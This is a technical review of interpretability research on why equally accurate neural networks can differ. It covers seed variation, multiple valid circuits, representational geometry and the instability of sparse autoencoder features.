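Ordinary test scores often predict performance on new kinds of data very well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models with different architectures, training settings and amounts of data, on tasks including everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife. Accuracy on unfamiliar data was strongly correlated with accuracy on familiar data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images.

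This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality. BiT beats ResNet-50 by 10 points on ImageNet and by 26 on ObjectNet, whereas the standard deviation between seeds on ObjectNet is at most half a point. Accuracy on the ordinary test set is therefore a good guide to which kind of model will do better on new data, but it does little to distinguish between runs with equal scores.

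Some shifts also cause only small differences in accuracy between networks. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and estimated that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points on ordinary images and 0.26 on sketches, which is a large relative increase but still a small spread. Networks with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images, although their ObjectNet accuracies were nearly equal. Much of this increase in disagreement is to be expected, because the networks are wrong on three out of four ObjectNet images, but it shows that even predictable accuracy can be a poor guide to individual predictions.

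### Choosing among equally accurate networks

Training with several seeds shows whether a behaviour is typical of a method or peculiar to one run. But picking the seed with the best ordinary test score barely improves accuracy on other test examples. When Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

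An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which makes decisions less dependent on one seed, and disagreement between its members can flag unusual inputs. But if most members use the same shortcut, so will the ensemble. McCoy and colleagues' runs averaged 19% accuracy on swapped sentences, so a majority vote would probably do worse there than the best single run. D'Amour and colleagues also warn that averaging may not beat a carefully chosen network. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes other ways to reduce disagreement, such as using validation data to correct models that are biased in the region around a case. This correction requires validation data that resemble the case.

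D'Amour and colleagues put more weight on stress tests designed for the network's intended use. These tests can compare performance across groups of people, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the prediction changes. In the BERT experiments, success on one stress test was often only weakly related to success on another, so choosing a network by a single test does little to prevent failures on others.

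In their study of acute kidney injury, they trained 15 networks on hospital records to predict the condition up to 48 hours ahead, then shifted the recorded time of day in the test data. After the shift, two networks that differed only in their random seed each changed many decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time stamps was just as accurate on the ordinary test, so it didn't need a signal that might change from one hospital to another.

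## Can one behaviour have several valid mechanistic explanations?

McCoy and colleagues needed a stress test to show that equally accurate BERT runs used different strategies. Mechanistic interpretability researchers instead look inside the network, usually for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. They often write about "the" circuit for a behaviour, which implies that a network can have only one.

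### Finding and testing a circuit

Much of this research uses one small language task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) says the task is appealing because the right answer is a single token and the names, places and sentence templates are easy to vary. Researchers often count an answer as right if the model scores "Mary" above "John".

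They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and the MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers). An edge runs from one component to a later one that receives its output. Because every component adds to the residual stream, almost every pair has an edge. GPT-2 small has 156 components but 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

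Activation patching measures what a component contributes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and store all the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the task depends on. In the example, this could be a prompt with three different names.
3. Repeat one of the runs with a single component's activation swapped in from the other, and measure how the output changes.

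Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 4 points on the original prompt. If swapping in a head's corrupted activation cuts the lead to 1, the head seems to account for 3 of the 4 points.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with something simpler, such as zero or its average, and the result can depend on which replacement is used. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But swapping in the same neurons' values from questions about other countries also did almost nothing, because those values hardly vary from country to country. The answer depends on these neurons being active, but they don't seem to hold information about the particular country.

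Automated methods apply such tests to the whole graph. ACDC, which Conmy and others introduced in 2023, works backwards from the output. It patches one edge at a time and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. Researchers then check whether the circuit can do the task when they patch everything else (sufficiency), and whether the network fails when they patch the circuit (necessity).

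If either of two edges can do the same job, the circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it tries to delete them. It deletes the first one it tries and then has to keep the other, so different orders give different circuits. Each circuit passes the sufficiency test, but both fail the necessity test because the deleted edge is still in the full network and can do the job.

### Backup components

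In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Name-mover heads raise the score of the indirect object's name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's name. Backup name-mover heads normally do little, but they take over when researchers ablate the main name movers.

Ablation therefore understates a name mover's effect. If the name mover adds 3 points to Mary's lead, and the backups add 2 when it is removed, the lead falls by only 1.

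*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of compensation between whole layers. When one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. They found self-repair in every family, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes it overshot, leaving the output stronger than before the ablation.

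Part of the repair came from the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has length 10, and the other heads contribute 4 units to Mary's lead. After normalisation, their contribution is 0.4. If removing one head shortens the stream to 8, the same 4 units become 0.5, so the other heads' effect grows by a quarter even though their output hasn't changed. Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and erase less when the head is gone. So self-repair doesn't always involve a spare component that does the same job.

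More recent work shows that testing connections one at a time can miss their role completely. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, cut three edges in GPT-2 small that form a path from the input, through the first MLP block and a late attention head, to the output. Cutting any one of them left the model at least 99.8% accurate on the indirect-object task, but cutting any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%, worse than guessing between the two names.

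### Every explanation of a tiny network

A single network can also have several circuits that each pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept the labellings that were consistent from one layer to the next. The circuits had 536 valid labellings each on average.
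- Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that could play the part of each gate. To test a match, they set a gate to the value it would have for a different input, did the same to the matching neurons, and checked that the algorithm and the network still gave the same output. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches between them.

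Each of four stages therefore had more than one valid answer: choosing a circuit, interpreting it, choosing an algorithm, and locating that algorithm in the network.

A smaller example shows how spare neurons add interpretations. When a and b are each 0 or 1, relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1) computes XOR. The second neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. The first neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2. If every output above 0 counts as "true", it computes OR, and the network computes "OR but not AND". If only 2 counts as "true", the first neuron also computes AND. That interpretation is inconsistent because both neurons are "false" for (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different XOR outputs.

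If we split the first neuron into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, the function stays the same. But we can now label one copy AND as long as we label the other OR. The two copies therefore have three valid labellings, compared with one for the single neuron.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number that Méloux and colleagues found rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

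These counts overstate the disagreement, since adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But some of the explanations do describe different algorithms, and the tests can't distinguish between them.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. Their search gave every edge a trainable on-off switch and favoured small circuits that could do the task with all other edges set to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

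For the indirect-object task, this gave two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both were 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks or groups of tasks, pairs of circuits were 91% to 100% accurate and shared 5% to 11% of their combined edges.

Removing either of the two circuits cut accuracy to about 46%, even though more than nine-tenths of the other circuit remained. This counts against Chen and colleagues' conclusion that several circuits support the task independently during normal operation. If the second circuit were a complete alternative inside the running network, the network should still have performed the task without the first. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

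The shared edges seem to be important. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas chance would give none with circuits this small. Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate, and the three that form the path described earlier reached 86.7%.

This path keeps only the attention head's value input. Without query and key inputs, the head's attention can't depend on the words, so the head can do little more than compare how often each name appears. That is enough here because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. A circuit that works in isolation may therefore use a shortcut that contributes little to the full network's behaviour.

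To show that even the three-edge path is dispensable, Chen and colleagues banned those edges and searched again. They found no accurate circuit for the whole task, but they did find one for each of its two name orders. The right answer is always the first name in one order and the second name in the other, so a circuit that always picked the first name would be right on every example of one order and wrong on the rest. The successful searches may have found circuits of this kind, so they are weak evidence that the network has another way to identify the indirect object.

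### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can have few edges in common and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model receives five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The researchers could use common or rare words without changing the task.

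They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with words from four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. Three runs per condition for each model gave 75 circuits. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The accuracy columns compare each circuit's performance on its own condition with its performance on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
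|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped little more than two from different bands, and circuits worked almost as well on the other conditions as on their own. One exception is not visible in the averages. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

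The circuits also share a core, but how much accuracy it recovers depends on how it is defined. Edges found in all five conditions recover from 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. An individual circuit can lack some of the edges in this larger core.

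This result is informative only if the method can detect two different mechanisms. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recall from the table depended on MLP blocks.

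The circuit search detected the difference in all six. Repeated circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and were almost perfectly interchangeable. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was 57.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore distinguish separate mechanisms, at least in small models where the mechanisms are in different types of component.

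It remains unclear whether the Pythia models contain several complete routes for copying. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest, so no complete alternative remained. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence suggests that circuit extraction is unstable and edges are interchangeable, but doesn't settle whether the model has independent pathways. Their circuits also include or exclude each edge for the whole prompt, so they would miss differences in where in the prompt an edge is used.

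### Circuits that fail on different examples

Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would explain a model the same way in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task with 15,840 combinations of published settings, including different kinds of ablation, scoring and prompt. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

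The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. The most common description, which applied to 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour happens mainly in early layers. The next most common, which applied to 28%, was that it happens mainly in late layers. Even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in whether the early, middle or late layers were most important. For random sets of edges, the figure was 38%.

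Mahale also recorded which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's κ was only 0.015, so the agreement was almost exactly what chance would give. Mahale concludes that the circuits can't be versions of one mechanism.

That conclusion is too strong, because many of the circuits barely worked. A third of them had only ten edges, and average accuracy at different sizes ranged from 51% to 95%. Circuits with near-chance accuracy can't be expected to agree. Among accurate circuits, a low κ means only that their few errors fall on different examples. Two circuits with 95% accuracy and independent errors, like the two classifiers earlier, would disagree on only 9.5% of examples, but their κ would be zero even if both used the same method and were missing different minor edges.

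Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits may be similar in this respect. For models above 70M parameters, pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Given accuracies between 88% and 96%, independent errors would produce agreement on 79% to 92%. The evidence for a common mechanism is therefore the transfer between conditions and the positive control, not the example-by-example agreement. Mahale's results are better evidence about the tools. An analyst who reports one circuit from one choice of settings can't assume that a second analyst would find the same one.

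### Confidence and the number of alternatives

The number of alternatives also depends on how much change the test requires. Yavuz studied questions that need two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model rank the intermediate step above the answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

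Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer led by less than 4 points, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more.

Arithmetic could explain this, because the neurons' effects mostly add together. If each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by half a point, overturning a lead of just under 2 points takes four neurons, and the 12 can be split into three separate sets of four. Overturning a lead of just under 5 points takes ten neurons, and any two sets of ten must overlap. The explanation therefore looks closer to unique when the model is confident, even though the neurons are equally redundant in both cases. The finding is tentative because Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after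 seeing some of the data, and the subsets come from 12 preselected neurons rather than whole circuits.

### Different networks, different circuits

Separately trained networks can differ from each other more than circuits within one network do. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate.

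To find the units that held the running answer, He and colleagues replaced the activations of a set of units with those from another sequence and checked whether the output changed accordingly. They defined the circuit size as the smallest number of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They also tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on the indirect-object task. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer. Each of the other five needed two, and exactly one pair of its 144 heads was enough. So an explanation in terms of whole heads can be unique at a fixed success rate, even if the edges around those heads are interchangeable.

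Circuit size is a crude measure of mechanism. If the best pair of heads succeeds 94% of the time in one model and 96% in another, a 95% threshold gives different circuit sizes for nearly identical models. In one of the language models, the circuit size at this threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Unequal sizes show that the answer is spread over the components differently, but not that the networks use different algorithms.

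Modular addition, which wraps around as on a 12-hour clock (10 + 5 = 3), is a clearer case of different algorithms. In 2023, Zhong and others reported that small transformers trained on such sums learn at least two algorithms, which they called the Clock and the Pizza.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two points, which is in the direction of 225 degrees. Doubling this angle also gives 450.

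The algorithms differ in how strongly they signal the answer. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint for 10 and 5 is only 0.26 from the centre. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, it is at the centre and has no direction. Experiments usually avoid exact opposites by using a prime number of positions. The networks also use several circles with different spacings, so numbers that are far apart on one can be close on another. Both algorithms can then get every sum right, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them, but only the Pizza algorithm's output scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

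### Which claims about a circuit survive

The more detailed a claim about a circuit is, the less likely it is to hold for alternative circuits. A list of edges is the least reliable claim, because another run of the same method may return a different list. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits for all five conditions included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads. The explanation that the model copies with induction heads therefore holds across the conditions, even though the edges vary.

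Sometimes two conflicting explanations are partial descriptions of the same fact. In the XOR example, the neuron that outputs 0, 1 or 2 holds the sum of the two inputs. The label OR captures only whether the sum is above 0, and the label AND captures only whether it is 2. "This neuron adds the inputs" is compatible with both labels and more informative than either. Similarly, at a coarse level, both modular addition algorithms find the angle of the sum on a circle. But that description leaves out the difference between them that predicts their output scores.

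He et al. show that some claims about circuits can be true even when the circuit isn't unique. For example, the claim that at most three heads are enough to carry the answer stays true however many sets of three would work. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, using a statistical test that limits the chance of wrongly confirming one.

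Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts behaviour or lets people control it. For prediction, alternatives that agree on the relevant inputs are equally good. Control is harder when the aim is to remove a behaviour, because a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour may have a backup that still produces it after the circuit is gone. Researchers therefore have to retest the whole network after each attempt to remove the behaviour, including on inputs they didn't use to find the circuit.

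## Do networks that compute the same function represent it in the same way?

Besides looking for circuits, researchers compare networks by their representations, the patterns of activation that inputs produce in a layer. They don't have to identify each network's components to do this, so it works even for models with different architectures.

A layer's representation of an input is the list of its neurons' activations. Comparing two networks' lists entry by entry makes little sense, because their neurons may be in different orders and their layers may have different widths. Researchers usually compare which inputs produce similar activations within each network instead. Let H be a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input. Each entry of HᵀH is the dot product of two inputs' activations, which is large when both inputs strongly activate the same neurons. Reordering the neurons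 leaves HᵀH unchanged. This similarity matrix describes the layer's representational geometry, and researchers compare two networks by correlating the off-diagonal entries of their matrices. Neuroscientists use the same method to compare networks with brain recordings.

### How an unread neuron changes the geometry

Suppose a network has to output x₁, and we test it on the inputs A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 1). A single neuron, relu(x₁), is enough. Its activations are 1, 1 and 0, so A and B have a similarity of 1 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0.

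Adding a second neuron, relu(3x₂), with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change the function the network computes. But the activations for A, B and C are now (1, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 3), so B has a similarity of 9 with C and only 1 with A. The correlation between the old and new similarities is −0.41.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, by Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), proves that a broad class of symmetries in networks with one hidden layer affects representations through only three operations and their inverses. These operations' effects on HᵀH are easy to calculate because HᵀH is the sum of vvᵀ over all neurons, where v lists a neuron's activations.

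- Adding features: new neurons can add terms to the sum as long as their effects on the output are zero or cancel out.
- Duplicating features: splitting a neuron into k copies that share its outgoing weight multiplies its term by k.
- Scaling features: multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a, and dividing its outgoing weights by a, multiplies its term by a².

Theiss and colleagues call terms "essential" if they come from features that the function needs, and "auxiliary" otherwise. A wider layer can have more auxiliary terms. If the layer is wide enough and the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, the network's geometry can generally have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference geometry, without changing the function. For P test inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough, which is 4,949 for 100 images.

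### Two families of XOR networks

Theiss and colleagues also trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, using −1 and 1 as the input values. In 296 runs, the loss fell almost to zero. Most of these networks belonged to one of six types, which form two families. One family uses only the difference between the inputs and the other uses only their sum. With the weights rescaled to whole numbers, one type from each family is:

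- Network 1: 2·relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(x₂ − x₁ + 2) + 1
- Network 2: relu(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·relu(x₁ + x₂) − 1

Both networks output 1 when the inputs have different signs and −1 when they have the same sign. The table gives their similarity matrices. The last column is for network 1 with an extra neuron, relu(10(x₁ + x₂ + 2)), whose outgoing weight is zero.

| Pair of inputs | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 1 with extra neuron |
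|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 800 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 808 |

The correlation between the similarities in network 1 and those in network 2 is −0.03. These networks give the same outputs on the four training inputs but compute different functions. At (0, 0), for example, network 1 outputs −1 and network 2 outputs 1.

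Network 1 with the extra neuron computes exactly the same function as network 1, but the correlation between their geometries is only −0.02. The enlarged network's geometry has a correlation above 0.99 with that of network 2, which computes a different function. Theiss and colleagues built their examples by applying symmetries to trained solutions, so they show that networks computing the same function can have very different geometries, but not that training produces them.

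### When the geometry becomes unique

The ambiguity can disappear if we choose the network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases among all those that the symmetries connect. A neuron whose output is unused adds to this sum without affecting the network's output, so its weights are zero in the chosen network, and the auxiliary terms vanish.

Minimising the sum also fixes the scale of the remaining features. The earlier ReLU neuron, whose two weights must multiply to 6, then has both weights equal to √6. Its activation is √6·relu(x), so its term in HᵀH has a weight of 6, the same as its weight in the function. Splitting the neuron into two equal copies gives two terms of weight 3, which add up to the same matrix. Each feature is therefore weighted in HᵀH by how much it contributes to the output.

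The geometry is unique under some further conditions, including a form of linear independence between the features' contributions. All six types of XOR solution meet these conditions. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights, but ordinary training may not reach the exact minimum. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Despite this freedom, separately trained networks often have similar representations. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which networks with different initialisations developed similar features. In 2024, Huh and others proposed the broader Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that, as models get larger and better, their representations converge across architectures, tasks and modalities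 (kinds of data, such as images and text) towards one that reflects the statistical structure of the world.

Their main test gives images to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each image, it finds the ten other images closest to it in the vision model, does the same for its caption in the language model, and counts how many pairs appear in both lists. If two of the ten match, the overlap is 0.2. With 1,024 image–caption pairs, chance would give about 0.01. This measure, called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, rises with the language model's ability.

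One proposed explanation for why models' representations converge is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so more capable models have fewer ways to differ. Theiss and colleagues object that this needn't hold if networks grow along with their tasks, because the extra neurons allow more representations of each solution. The convergence would then have to come from something besides the function, such as the data, the architecture or a bias towards small weights.

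Training can make a representation depend less on the network underneath. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained small layers on top of 500 fixed, randomly connected units and varied the units' settings. During training, an index that equals 1 when a summary of the learned representation carries no detectable information about the settings rose from 0.78 to 0.96. The index still reached about 0.85 with scrambled training targets, so part of the rise didn't depend on learning the task.

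### Is the convergence real?

Larger models can appear more alike for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the cosine between two centred similarity matrices. CKA uses all pairs of inputs, not only the closest ones as nearest-neighbour overlap does.

The expected CKA of two unrelated representations is above zero and grows with their width relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons, and deeper models give more chances of a high score.

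To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions and recalculated the highest score each time. They took roughly the 95th percentile of these scores, τ, as the new zero, rescaled the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and set negative values to zero. For example, if s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is about 0.17.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. They say the trend in CKA disappears, which seems too strong given the remaining correlation of 0.45.

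In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. Suppose the best layer pair has a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.2. Calibrated on its own, it would score 0.375. But if another layer pair has a chance level of 0.45, the calibration subtracts 0.45 from the best score instead, which gives 0.09 after rescaling. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum score changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they used the middle or last layer instead, the trend kept its sign. They therefore consider it an open question whether models converge in their overall geometry.

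The neighbour evidence is also sensitive to the size of the test set. Koepke and others (2026) found that the overlap collapses on larger sets when the number of neighbours stays fixed, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that the larger sets make the test stricter, because ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 images but only the closest 0.01% of 100,000. In their experiments, the overlap was nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew with the test set. Two models could therefore both group photographs of dogs together but differ in which photographs they place closest to each other.

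*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for shared structure that doesn't depend on exact distances. One of its measures uses minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs while keeping the total length of the connections as short as possible. Shi and colleagues note that these trees always connect each input to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of models they studied, these nearest-neighbour connections made up about 88% of the connections that the two models' trees shared, so the trees add little evidence beyond what comparing nearest neighbours already provides.

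The choice of measure can determine the answer in advance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* notes that convergence becomes nearly trivial if any linear transformation may be used to align the two representations. For example, 100 inputs usually have linearly independent activations in a layer of 768 neurons, so a linear transformation can map these activations to any other 100 vectors. If the distances between activations must match exactly instead, models with different designs will almost always fail the test.

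Architecture also accounts for some of the similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), randomly initialised language models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. That baseline doesn't directly explain agreement between vision and language models, which have different designs and inputs. The trained language models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, so similar representations are weak evidence that two models reason in the same way or reason well.

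### More features than neurons

So far, each neuron has stood for one feature, but in a real network a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space.

Two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, the dot products of the activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature values. If the first two features are both active, the values after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature appears at half strength. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active together.

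A layer like this has no spare neurons, but its weights are still redundant. Suppose the two neurons have no activation function. Six weights map the three features to these neurons, and six more map them to three ReLU neurons that recover the features. As in an attention head's value-output pair, we can insert any invertible 2 × 2 matrix and its inverse between the two sets of weights without changing the output, so four of the twelve directions in weight space have no effect.

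If the second of the two middle neurons is deleted, however, the three features have activations of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the second and third features can no longer be distinguished. A network can therefore be crowded, with many features sharing few dimensions, and still have redundant weights, because many combinations of weights produce the same result.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions shared between neurons, researchers can look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The encoder computes which dictionary entries, or latents, are active and how strongly. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its vector and adds up the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most latents inactive. In the common TopK version, only the k largest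 latents stay active.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether training a sparse autoencoder finds the same features each time. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They then found the best one-to-one matching between the two sets of latents, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

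Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Some of these had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

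Smaller dictionaries are more consistent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched between seeds with 512 latents and 54.5% with 32,768, although the larger autoencoders also had twice as many active latents. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an autoencoder with only 15 latents had an average match of 93.3%.

### Unstable tools and different networks

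Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders applied to the same frozen network, so the differences they found come from the autoencoders. These differences don't show that separately trained networks have different features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initialisation. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable latents, but it levelled off at about 8%.

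The unstable latents were active less often, and many responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them changed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents did.

The individual unstable vectors changed with the seed, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the vectors they learned for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of vectors can describe the same plane. The experiment shows that this ambiguity can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

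When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so consistency depends at least partly on the network. An automated method for explaining latents could still give these autoencoders high scores, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a feature is real.

Autoencoders can also learn matching features from networks that differ internally. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared autoencoders for separately trained small transformers and found that at least 98% of the autoencoders' features matched, using a looser threshold of 0.5. Yet the transformers' weights were structurally different, and a component's causal role in one transformer poorly predicted its role in another.

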